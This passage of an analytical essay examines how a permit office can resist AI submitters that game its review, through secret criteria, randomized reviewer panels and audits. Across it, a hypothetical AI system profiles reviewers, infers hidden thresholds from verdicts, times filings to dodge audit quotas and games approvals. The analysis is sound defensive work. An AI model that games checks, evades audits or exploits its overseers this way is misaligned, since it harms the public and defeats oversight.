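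It matters that an office chooses its rule and how much to disclose about it together. In a test on US employment data, Hikri and Rosenfeld first designed a rule for full publication and then added uncertainty around it. As they added more, accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than guessing on that data. An office that keeps its existing rule and only becomes vague about it could lose accuracy in a similar way.

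Cheap polish undermines this defense, as it did the higher bar. If an AI system can add a point for $10, a submitter can make an undeserving application satisfy both of two possible rules for $300. The office would need at least 67 possible rules to make gaming unprofitable, and no permit application has that many sections.

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the gatekeeper can also release a set of rules that includes the true one. Applicants start with beliefs about how likely each rule is, discard the rules outside the set, and aim for the best average result rather than planning for the worst case.

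In one example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and those at 1.9 or above deserve to pass. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by some amount takes that much effort, in the same units. If the gatekeeper publishes its rule, the best bar is 2. Everyone above 1 then climbs to 2, so the gate wrongly approves everyone between 1 and 1.9 and is right only 55% of the time. Now suppose that applicants think the bar is 1.8 with 90% probability and 2 with 10%, and that the gatekeeper confirms only that it is one of the two. Undeserving applicants climb to 1.8 at most, because going on to 2 takes more effort than the extra 10% chance of approval seems to be worth. Deserving applicants are close enough to go on to 2, so if the bar is in fact 2, the gate makes no mistakes.

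The gatekeeper hasn't lied, but its success depends on applicants believing in a bar that it doesn't use. In this example, everyone between 0.9 and 1.8, or 45% of all applicants, pays to reach 1.8 and is still rejected. An AI submitter would also see its applications rejected repeatedly at 1.8, and would soon stop believing that 1.8 was the bar.

Two papers give little reason to hide only the pass mark. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that an uncertain pass mark has the same effect as making it harder for applicants to change, and cannot raise the best accuracy a gate could achieve. Cohen and colleagues find that if applicants consider every mark in a published range equally likely, and the range is narrow enough for them to bother, those who can reach the top of the range aim for it. Hiding which criteria count can help more, because applicants then have to be good at several things.

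Which criteria to hide also depends on whether wrongful approvals or wrongful rejections do more harm. In a setting with a single score and a bar no lower than the true standard, Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the full rule minimizes wrongful rejections. Releasing nothing never leads to more wrongful approvals than full publication, and sometimes leads to fewer. These results favor publishing the parking rule, since a mistaken approval there does little harm. They give some support to keeping fire safety criteria secret, but only those that fail Cofone and Strandburg's test, which excludes a lane's width because it passes.

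### How secrets wear out

All of these schemes assume that applicants stay uncertain, but every decision under a fixed rule reveals something about it. If the office names three sections and always uses the same one, two well-chosen applications are enough to identify it. The first meets the requirement in only one section. If it fails, the second meets the requirement in only one of the other two.

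A fixed list of secret checks lasts longer but can be worth more to a submitter that discovers it. Suppose the office always checks the same ten of its 100 requirements, with a $20,000 penalty meant to enforce all 100. The AI submitter skips a different requirement in each of 100 applications, which takes two and a half months. It pays ten penalties, or $200,000, and saves $100,000 by skipping requirements, so the search costs it $100,000. It can then skip the 90 unchecked requirements and save $90,000 on every application, which recovers that cost by the second application.

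The office can change a secret that has leaked, but changing it every month may not be often enough. Even if the office reset all eight hidden thresholds each month, the AI system could still use its 40 bare verdicts to narrow the range of possible values for each threshold to 1/32 of its width, as long as the verdicts arrived promptly. Monthly resets would also mean that honest applicants who prepared for the old thresholds would fail, reviewers would have to learn new ones, and two identical plans filed a few weeks apart could get different answers.

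Many thresholds also have a right value. If a heavy storm requires a drain that carries 512 liters a second, a threshold of 600 wastes the homeowner's money, and a threshold of 450 allows a drain too small to keep the street from flooding. The office cannot keep changing such a number to confuse an AI system without making worse decisions.

The office can, however, draw a new set of ten checks for each application with almost no effort. An applicant who meets all 100 requirements never has to adjust, and knowing which requirements the office checked last time doesn't help predict the next draw. The AI system can still learn how many checks the office makes, so the penalty has to be large enough to deter a submitter that knows the odds.

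## Rotating and randomizing reviewers

A gatekeeper can change who reviews submissions without changing its criteria. Assigning reviewers unpredictably makes a submitter less likely to get one whose habits it has learned. Rotating them also keeps any one reviewer from reading the same submitter so often that she stops looking closely. These aims call for different arrangements, because a published rota can keep reviewers attentive but also lets an AI submitter time its filing to get a particular reviewer.

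The permit office sends each application to whichever three reviewers are free, so the selection may not be random, even though it looks that way. If a lenient reviewer works on Saturdays, an AI system with dated records can detect that plans filed on Friday night are approved more often. The office would do better to draw the names by lot after an application arrives.

### The chance of meeting a learned reviewer

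Suppose a submitter has learned m of the A reviewers in a pool, meaning that it can predict their votes well enough to write for them. The office draws R reviewers for each application. There are C(A, R) possible panels, where C(A, R) is the number of ways to choose R people from A, and C(A − m, R) of them contain no learned reviewer. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − C(A − m, R) / C(A, R)

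If the developer's AI system has learned 20 of the office's 60 reviewers, 9,880 of the 34,220 possible panels contain none of the 20, so P, the chance that a randomly drawn panel includes at least one of them, is about 71%. If the pool had 600 reviewers and the system had still learned only 20, P would be about 10%.

One learned reviewer cannot approve a plan alone, because the office requires two votes out of three. The chance of drawing two or more falls much faster as the pool grows:

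| Reviewers in the pool | At least one of 20 learned reviewers | At least two | Readings the AI system gets per reviewer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 71% | 26% | 24 |
| 120 | 42% | 7% | 12 |
| 300 | 19% | 1.2% | 4.8 |
| 600 | 10% | 0.3% | 2.4 |

A pool of 600 would do the same 3,000 readings a month as the present 60, but the office would have to recruit and train 540 more people, and each reviewer would get a tenth of the practice. The protection would also weaken as the AI system learned more of the reviewers. At 2.4 readings per reviewer a year, it would need ten years to learn as much about each one as it now learns in a year. If it eventually learned 200 of the 600, P would be back at 70%.

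Larger panels help a little. With five reviewers and three votes needed, the AI system would face at least one reviewer it has learned 88% of the time, but it would have learned a majority of the panel only 20% of the time, compared with 26% now. The larger panels would require 2,000 extra readings a month.

### When someone can steer the assignment

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, prove general limits on the chance of such a meeting. They study collusion at scientific conferences, where members of a ring give one another's papers top scores, so m is the number of allies an author has among the reviewers. They define an exposure index, E = Rm/(A − 1), which is the average number of allies on a paper's panel. They subtract 1 because the author is in the pool but cannot review her own paper. Under random assignment, the chance of meeting at least one ally lies between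 1 − e^(−E) and E.

The developer is not in the permit office's pool, so E is Rm/A. With 20 learned reviewers in a pool of 60, E is 1 and the limits are 63% and 100%. With the same 20 in a pool of 600, E is 0.1 and the limits are 9.5% and 10%. The theorem carries over because it depends only on who meets whom. The paper's figures on how many acceptances a ring wins don't carry over, because an ally approves whatever she receives, while a learned reviewer is only easier to write for.

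Their other theorem concerns bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to read. If a conference grants each ally's bid with probability π and then fills the remaining places at random, a submitter with m allies has at least a 1 − (1 − π)^m chance of meeting one, however large the reviewer pool is. Li and colleagues simulated a conference with 10,000 reviewers, four reviewers per paper, and a ring of 20. Under random assignment, ring members met an ally on 0.77% of their papers, and collusion won acceptance for 0.243%. When the conference granted 10% of allies' bids, those figures rose to 87% and 42.7%. When it granted 30%, collusion won acceptance for 71.0% of the ring's papers. To keep the chance of a meeting below 10% for a ring of this size, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of allies' bids.

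Permit reviewers do not bid, but an office might let them pick files from a queue. If each of the 20 reviewers the AI system had learned had an independent 10% chance of picking a given plan, at least one of them would pick it 88% of the time, whether the pool was 60 or 600. This would require no agreement with the developer. The reviewers might prefer files that are easy to read, and an AI system that had learned their tastes could write such files.

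A rota lets the submitter influence who reviews its plans by choosing when to submit them. Suppose the office divides its reviewers into five teams of 12 that take turns handling all large projects for a month, and the AI system has learned eight members of one team. If it holds its weakest plans until that team's month, the panel will include two or more reviewers it has learned 76% of the time. If the office drew panels from all 60 reviewers, this would happen 26% of the time, even if the system had learned 12 more reviewers on other teams.

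### Capping the chance of any one match

Purely random assignment would send many submissions to people who know little about them. Conferences therefore usually compute a similarity score for each pair of reviewer and paper, and choose the assignment with the highest total. That makes the result predictable, and a reviewer who wants a certain paper can lie about her interests to get it. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, propose a compromise:

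1. The organizers set a cap on the probability that any given reviewer receives any given paper, say 50%.
2. A computer finds the probabilities that give the highest average total similarity. They must respect the cap and each reviewer's maximum load, and give every paper the right number of reviewers.
3. The computer draws one actual assignment that matches those probabilities.

In the last step, the algorithm finds a closed loop of reviewers and papers whose matches are still uncertain. It alternately raises and lowers the probabilities around the loop until at least one reaches 0 or 1. It chooses the direction at random, with odds that keep every probability unchanged on average, and repeats the process until no match is uncertain. A separate coin toss for each pair would leave some papers with too many reviewers and others with too few.

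The loss in match quality depends on how many good matches a paper has. Suppose six permit reviewers can read a hillside plan, with similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The best panel of three has a total score of 2.4. Under a 50% cap, each of the six has an even chance of a place, and the average total is 1.95, or 81% of the best. The office could not set a lower cap for this plan, because six probabilities below one half add up to less than three, and the panel needs three reviewers.

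Real conferences lose less similarity between reviewers and papers. On data from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, capping each reviewer's chance of getting a given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible similarity. Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who bid dishonestly to get a particular paper. Under ordinary assignment, the eighth-best match for a paper never received it without bidding but could guarantee it by bidding, and even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. With the cap, no reviewer's chance of getting the paper could exceed 50%.

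Versions of this method are now in use. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large AI conference matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers. The algorithm kept 97.2% of the best possible match quality. It also discouraged assigning two people to review each other's papers when both had bid to do so, and cut the number of such pairs from 950 to none. But bidding still mattered a great deal, since more than half of the 16,010 reviewers who had bid for at least one paper received only papers they had bid for.

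The same team's technical paper, *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026), explains how the algorithm spreads the chances across reviewers. The algorithm scores a match of probability x at (x − 0.1x²) times its similarity, so each increase in probability adds less to the score than the one before. One certain reviewer scores 0.9 times the similarity, while two equally suitable reviewers with a 50% chance each score a combined 0.95 times. In a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, about 27 reviewers had some chance of receiving the average paper, compared with four under ordinary assignment, and match quality fell by 2.6%. Those experiments capped the probability of each match at 90%, so some matches could still be close to certain.

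Caps protect less against an AI submitter than against a dishonest reviewer. They limit the chance of meeting one particular reviewer, but a submitter that has learned 20 reviewers can benefit from meeting any of them. With a 50% cap, the office could still draw every panel for a plan from six learned reviewers. It would get the 71% in the table only by capping each of the 60 reviewers at 5%, which is the same as choosing reviewers at random.

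### How many submissions it takes to find friendly reviewers

Some journals ask authors to suggest reviewers. In *How many submissions does it take to discover friendly suggested reviewers?*, Pessoa and Pressé (2022) simulated an author trying to work out which names to suggest. The author has ten names, half of them friends and half rivals, and suggests three with each paper. The editor picks one of the three at random and adds an outside reviewer. The author learns how many of the two reports were positive, but not who wrote them.

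In the simpler, "cynical" version, friends always approve, rivals always reject and the outsider approves half the time. The author needed about 70 submissions to be 95% confident of having found three friends. In the more realistic version, each paper has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that a neutral reviewer approves it. A friend in effect reads the paper twice and approves if either reading is favorable, which has probability q(2 − q). A rival approves only if both readings are favorable, which has probability q². The signal is weaker, so the author needed about 400 submissions. Sorting all ten names took about 1,500.

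Pessoa and Pressé conclude that the task is virtually unfeasible because hardly any scientist submits 400 papers in a lifetime. The permit office's AI submitter files 400 applications in ten months. It would reach the 70 submissions required in the cynical version in less than two months.

The search is easier in the model than it would usually be. The names never change, the editor always uses one of them, and friends stay friends throughout the search. Permit applicants cannot suggest reviewers, so the AI system would have to sort 60 people without choosing which of them might read a given plan. With anonymous votes, that would probably take far more than 400 applications.

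With named votes, it takes far fewer. Suppose a friendly permit reviewer approves three plans in four and an unfriendly one approves one in four, as the realistic version implies for submissions of middling quality. Each vote changes the odds that a reviewer is friendly by a factor of three. Once a reviewer has cast three more votes one way than the other, the odds are 27 to 1 and the AI system can be 96% sure of her type. This takes five to six readings on average. At two readings a month per reviewer, the system would identify a typical reviewer's type in about three months and most of the pool's in six.

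### Anonymity and bans on profiling

A gatekeeper can reveal who its reviewers are without publishing their names. Jecmen and colleagues point out that if a conference releases its similarity scores and a predictable assignment method, anyone can rerun the method and see who reviewed each paper. If the conference caps each reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper at 50%, the same release identifies nobody with more than 50% certainty. If a permit office's staff directory lists only one reviewer for the harbor district, every harbor applicant knows who read the plan. A reviewer's favorite phrases might also identify her to a system that has kept all her comments, so the office could use standard wording in its letters.

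Anonymity can harm honest applicants. A homeowner who doesn't know her reviewers' names cannot object that one of them is a neighbor with whom she has a boundary dispute. The office could ask reviewers to declare such conflicts, and ask applicants in advance whom they wish to exclude. But an AI submitter could use its exclusions to avoid strict reviewers, so the office would have to ask for a reason each time.

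France has tried to leave the names public and restrict what people do with them. A justice reform law of March 2019 forbids reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The law accompanied a plan to publish court decisions online in bulk, which would have made such comparisons easy.

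A similar ban could stop a company from selling profiles of permit reviewers, because the company would have to advertise them. It would be less effective against an AI system that keeps the same profiles in private files, because the office would have to inspect those files or infer their existence from how the applications changed with the reviewer. The ban would also block useful scrutiny, such as a newspaper comparing reviewers to show that one rejects far more plans from poor neighborhoods.

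### Reviewers who get used to a submitter

Reviewers may approve a submitter's work more readily as they grow used to it, even if the submitter learns nothing. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The reviews were done over seven months by 400 people, each of whom did at least ten. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

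Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have rationally come to trust agents whose code had proved sound, a growing backlog may have pushed them toward approval, or they may have stopped looking carefully. They favor the last, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved, and the study did not measure code quality directly.

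The size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, so reviewers were not simply seeing smaller ones. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which is evidence against a general increase in leniency. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading.

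An agent that had learned its reviewers could also have produced this pattern. However, among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for three of the four agents. This similarity suggests that the reviewers changed, although the comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotation so that no one person does too large a share of the reviews of AI code. They did not test whether it restores scrutiny, and it has a limited effect on the total number of these reviews. If AI systems prepared half of the permit office's applications, the average reviewer would read 25 AI-written plans a month, however the office assigned them. Rotation helps when a few people do most of the reviews. In Yu and colleagues' study, 52 of the 400 reviewers had done at least 50 reviews each.

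An office that already assigns reviewers at random has spread the load evenly. It could reduce a reviewer's load further by giving her some months without AI-written plans, but her colleagues would then have to read more of them. The study also recommends having a second person look at a plan whenever one reviewer has approved many in a row.

### Auditors in Gujarat and judges in Waco

Most field experiments on reviewer assignment come from settings where the party under review had been choosing its reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while independent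 measurements found that 59% did.

For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other technicians repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their emissions.

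The experiment introduced random assignment, independent pay and repeated measurements together, so we can't tell how much random assignment would achieve on its own. The permit office could apply the experiment's lesson to the engineers who sign drainage calculations, whom the developer chooses and pays. The office could collect the fee itself and pick an engineer at random from an approved list.

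A rule change at a US federal court isolates the effect of assignment better. Until July 2022, anyone who filed a patent suit in Waco, Texas, was almost certain to get Judge Alan Albright, a former patent litigator with a reputation for favoring patent owners. By 2021, a quarter of all US patent suits were filed there, according to *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024). The court then began distributing Waco's new patent cases among 12 judges. The updated version of the study finds that Albright's share of new cases fell from 100% to 11%, and that filings fell by 71%, from 76 a month to 22. Owners of valuable but relatively weak patents were especially likely to stop filing.

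Random assignment worked here even though everyone still knew the judge's habits. But it worked partly because plaintiffs could sue elsewhere or not at all. Developers who own a plot in a city have to apply to that city's permit office. Random assignment would not drive them away in the same way, but it would give them more reason to write plans that suit any reviewer.

The court's exception for related cases weakened the reform. The 11% covers only wholly new disputes. The law firm Goodwin (2023) counted all patent cases filed in Waco during the first seven months and found that Albright still received nearly half. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco’s Patent Cases* explains that the court sent each new complaint to the judge who had handled earlier cases with the same parties and patents, and Albright had handled most of those. A further order in 2024 required parties to give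 a good reason for moving a case to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases*.

A permit office could easily make the same exception, since having one panel read every phase of a large project is efficient. An AI submitter could exploit this by filing a few small first phases and building on whichever one drew a panel it had learned. If it had learned 20 of the 60 reviewers, four such filings would give it a 69% chance of drawing at least one panel where it had learned a majority of the members. The office could avoid this by drawing a new panel for each phase and giving it the earlier panel's notes.

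### Specialists, shared rubrics and luck

Random assignment sends some submissions to reviewers who lack the relevant expertise. Ganglmair and colleagues say the change in Waco replaced a fast specialist who may have been biased with slower judges who may be less biased but know less about patents. A gatekeeper can keep specialists by drawing only from qualified reviewers, but this shrinks the pool. If 15 permit reviewers understand hillside drainage and the developer builds only on hillsides, its AI system gets 96 readings a year from each of them instead of 24, and would soon learn them all. Drawing one specialist and two generalists for each plan would be safer, because a specialist the system has learned would then have only one of the three votes.

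Randomization also protects only to the extent that reviewers differ. If all 60 follow the same rubric, a submitter that has learned the rubric has learned every reviewer the office could draw. The same is true if they all ask one AI model for a recommendation and follow it. This risk is probably growing as review gets busier, and a large pool may contain only a few independent judges.

Using different models would help if the office also controlled which reviewers share a panel. Suppose the reviewers rely on three AI models, with 20 people using each, and the submitter has learned one of the models. If panels of three are drawn at random, reviewers who use that model form a majority 26% of the time. If the office instead takes one reviewer from each group, every panel includes one of them, but they never form a majority. Jecmen and colleagues worked out how to impose such a rule together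 with a cap on individual matches. They intended it for reviewers from the same university, whose opinions may not be independent. In one test on the ICLR data, with groups of 15, the rule reduced match quality no further than the 50% cap already had.

When reviewers differ, however, the outcome depends on who is drawn. In the NeurIPS experiment, 23% of decisions differed between the two committees, a figure that Li and colleagues used to calibrate their simulated conference. This disagreement would exist under any assignment method, but random assignment means that an applicant can lose through bad luck alone. Training reviewers to apply the standard more consistently would reduce the role of luck and leave an AI submitter with fewer personal habits to exploit. If one reviewer never opens the soil report, the best defense is to make her open it, although the submitter can then concentrate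 on learning the rule the reviewers all share.

Randomly drawn panels favor submitters who can try again. The homeowner gets one panel, while an AI submitter can refile a rejected plan unchanged and hope to draw more lenient reviewers. Sending the plan back to the same three reviewers would prevent this, but the submitter may have learned how they judge plans. The office could keep one of the original reviewers, who would recognize an unchanged plan, and draw the other two at random again.

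## Setting up randomized deep audits

Reviewers judge what the submitter wrote, however the permit office draws its panels. For a few applications chosen at random, the office should therefore also do a deep audit, in which it measures the drain, telephones the engineer who signed the calculation and makes its own estimate of the runoff. An AI submitter may know the habits of all 60 reviewers and still not know which of its applications will be audited. The office has to audit often enough that the risk of being caught outweighs the gain from gaming the review.

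### The audit rate that deters gaming

Let g be what a submitter gains when a gamed application gets through, compared with filing an honest one, and let F be its penalty if the office catches it. The office audits a share p of applications, and an audit exposes gaming with probability d. The office therefore catches a gamed application with probability pd, and the expected payoff from gaming is:

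(1 − pd)g − pdF

Gaming does not pay when this is negative, which happens when pd > g/(g + F).

Suppose g is 1 and F is 9, for example a gain of $10,000 and a penalty of $90,000. Then pd has to exceed 10%. If an audit exposes gaming half the time, p has to exceed 20%, so the office must audit more than 200 of its 1,000 monthly applications. (Lazear's model would require ten times the gain at these odds, but here a submitter that the office catches also loses the approval.)

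The required rate depends heavily on the penalty and on the quality of the audit:

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Audit exposes gaming 25% of the time | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| 9 | 40% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 19 | 20% | 10% | 6.3% |

The office can run fewer audits if each one is more likely to catch gaming. Raising d from 50% to 80% would reduce the number needed from 200 a month to about 125. If d is below g/(g + F), submitters gain on average from gaming even when the office audits everyone.

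The gain also varies between projects. If an operator stands to gain $30,000 from a gamed application and faces the same $90,000 penalty, the office must audit more than half of such applications to deter it.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule that he would profit from breaking. Suppose an audit costs the permit office $1,000 and an undetected gamed approval does $20,000 of damage, for instance by flooding a street. With the 50% detection rate and $90,000 penalty from above, the average payoffs are:

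| | Submitter files honestly | Submitter games |
|---|---|---|
| Office audits | Office −$1,000, submitter $0 | Office −$11,000, submitter −$40,000 |
| Office does not audit | Office $0, submitter $0 | Office −$20,000, submitter $10,000 |

If the office expects honest applications, it saves money by not auditing. But when it doesn't audit, submitters gain by gaming the review. That makes auditing worthwhile again, and when the office audits, submitters go back to filing honestly. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which the office audits 20% of applications and submitters game 10%. Applications then cost the office an average of $2,000 each, or $2 million a month in total.

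A higher penalty does not reduce gaming in this outcome. If the office raised F to $190,000, it would need to audit only 10% of applications to keep submitters indifferent, but submitters would still game 10% of their applications. An audit just pays for itself at that rate of gaming, which depends on the office's costs, not the submitter's.

The office does far better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose it promises to audit 21% of applications whatever it finds, and submitters believe the promise. Gaming then loses money, so everyone files honestly and the office pays only for the audits, at $210 per application. It audits about as often as before, but its costs fall by almost 90%. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria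 for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party will then comply.

The promise is hard to keep because a successful program finds nothing. After a year, the office would have paid for 2,520 audits and caught nobody, and someone would propose spending the money on something else. To protect the program, the city council could write a minimum audit rate into its permit rules, give the audits their own budget and make the office publish how many it carries out. If d is 50%, a year of clean audits would also let the office be 95% confident that submitters game fewer than about one application in 400.

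*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that an enforcer sometimes does better by letting offenders move first and then matching its effort to the amount of offending than by committing to a level of effort in advance. Which is better depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. A permit office would find it difficult to match its effort to the amount of gaming, because it learns about gaming mainly through audits. But it could promise a minimum audit rate and go above it when audits find more gaming than usual.

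A fixed number of audits can also run out. According to the abstract of a talk by the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel, published by MS2Discovery, an inspector's commitment can induce legal behavior only "as long as inspections remain". If the office finished its 210 audits by the 20th of the month, an AI submitter that kept count would hold its gamed applications until the 21st. The office should instead give every application the same chance of an audit, independently of the others. The monthly total would then usually fall between about 185 and 235, so the office would need spare staff.

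### Forty filings and one penalty

Suppose the office can audit only 5% of applications. If d is 50%, it has a 2.5% chance of catching any one gamed application. If the developer's AI system games all 40 applications it files in a month, the chance that the office catches at least one is 1 − 0.975^40, or 64%.

The risk of being caught looks serious, but it deters the developer only if the penalty extends beyond the application the office caught. With a penalty of $90,000 per caught application, the developer still makes an average profit of $7,500 on each gamed filing, or $300,000 a month on 40 filings.

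Suppose that catching one gamed filing leads the office to re-examine all 40, revoke every gamed approval and impose a single further penalty on the operator. If the re-examination finds every gamed filing, a penalty of about $228,000 makes gaming all 40 unprofitable. An operator that games only one filing a month is much less likely to be caught, so deterring it takes a penalty of $390,000. A one-month filing ban would cost the developer roughly that much if an honest approval is also worth $10,000.

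Twenty small builders who share one vendor's AI system would be harder to deter. If the system gamed all of their filings, the office would still have a 64% chance of catching at least one each month, but each builder, with two filings, would have only a 5% chance of being caught. Penalizing the builder it caught would leave the other nineteen and the vendor free to continue.

### Drawing the cases

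An audit program should leave the submitter no chance to adjust an application once it knows that an audit is coming. The permit office could proceed as follows:

1. The submitter files, and the office locks the application.
2. Reviewers decide as usual, without knowing whether an audit will follow.
3. The office draws a random sample that includes every submitter at no less than a minimum rate.
4. It adds applications that look risky or have a lot at stake.
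5. Auditors check the site, the building and the people named in the application.

Audits need a random source that submitters can't predict. If the office audited every application whose number ended in 3 or 7, an AI system would soon detect the pattern and time its filings to get other numbers. A computer's random number generator may also be predictable if the submitter can guess its starting value. Brazil has audited its towns by lottery since 2003 and holds the draws in public alongside the national lottery.

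The permit office could use state lottery results to choose which applications to audit. On Friday it publishes the numbers of all applications decided that week. On Saturday it joins the lottery's winning numbers to each application number and puts the result through a published hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. It audits every application whose result falls in the lowest fifth of the range. Nobody can predict the sample on Friday, and on Sunday anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the office did not spare or target particular applicants.

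The minimum rate has to apply even to submitters with spotless records. In Brazil, a town that had just been audited was exempt from the next three to twelve lotteries, depending on the period. An AI submitter with the same exemption could safely game the review until the exemption ended. If a clean record lowered the audit rate, it could also file honestly for a year and then start gaming.

Risk-based audits focus effort where gaming is likely or would do the most damage, but a submitter can learn what triggers them. For example, if the office audits drainage reports under ten pages, the AI system will write eleven-page ones. The random sample limits the benefit of such tricks and shows the office how much gaming its risk criteria miss.

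Auditors must also look at something the submitter cannot rewrite. If an audit begins with an email asking for the original drainage calculation, an AI system can produce a convincing one before it replies. The office could require everyone to file such records at the start, which it would open only in an audit, or it could get soil results directly from the laboratory.

### Roads in Indonesia

The best evidence on checking substance comes from a national program in Indonesia that gave villages about $8,800 each, mostly to surface dirt roads. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of the projects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on Java. In 283 of them, officials learned after the money was awarded, but before construction, that their project was certain to be audited.

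Olken measured theft separately from the government's audits. His engineers dug ten core samples from each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. They also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost in honest construction.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a wider measure that included culverts and retaining walls showed a similar drop that met the threshold. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterward, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

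In villages that were certain of an audit, almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for. One reason is that the auditors mostly found faults in the paperwork. They reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but typical problems were an informal tender (38%) or missing receipts (17%), which seldom prove theft. In the deterrence condition, this means p was close to 1 but d was low. d would probably be even lower against an AI submitter, because it would not leave out receipts.

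The penalty was often weak too, since prosecutions of village officials were rare. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose heads faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors did not check for that, and an AI submitter might similarly shift its gaming to whatever the permit office's auditors don't check.

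Each audit cost $335, plus $31 of villagers' time, and reduced theft by an estimated $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have been better value, because costs rise in proportion to the number of audits while the effect may level off. The experiment did not test those rates.

### Lotteries in Brazil and tax audits in Denmark

Brazil's program audited towns at much lower rates. By February 2015, it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 towns. A typical lottery gave a town a 1.3% chance of an audit, and over a mayor's term the chance ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent one to two weeks in each town, checking a random selection of federally funded projects. They examined the accounts, visited building sites and verified that public services existed.

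Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns on their first audit with towns that had been audited before. Because the lottery chose both groups, the comparison shows the effect of a past audit. Towns with a past audit had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption but no significant reduction in mismanagement. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better. A past audit also made a later police crackdown or conviction about 20% more likely. In their model, fear of such legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption.

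One experiment is closer to what a permit office might do. In 2009 the Brazilian government told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. A believable threat of an audit at an intermediate rate can therefore reduce misconduct, though it falls well short of stopping all of it.

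*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits and the letters both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income reported by employers, banks and other third parties, where there was almost no evasion to begin with. A permit office might therefore get more from requiring an independent soil report with every application than from a large increase in audits.

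None of these submitters was an AI system. An AI submitter may respond more precisely to the true odds than a mayor or taxpayer, which would make audits above the threshold more effective and audits below it less effective.

### Tests that a submitter can recognize

Volkswagen showed how a submitter can defeat an audit by recognizing it. The company installed software in its diesel cars that turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected an official emissions test. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported for the Associated Press that Volkswagen had used the software to deceive the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for seven years.

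Selecting cases at random is of little use if the check itself is predictable. The EPA already picked some cars at random for extra laboratory tests, but that did not help because the cars' software could recognize the test.

The EPA (2015) told manufacturers that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test any vehicle in conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. A manufacturer could therefore no longer pass by preparing only for the published test. The permit office could likewise vary what its auditors check and how. An auditor might measure a drain after heavy rain in one audit and phone the engineer for an explanation of a figure in another.

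However, surprise inspections do not always find more problems than announced ones. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed the inspection would come just before it. At 12 hospitals, the inspectors arrived about three months early.

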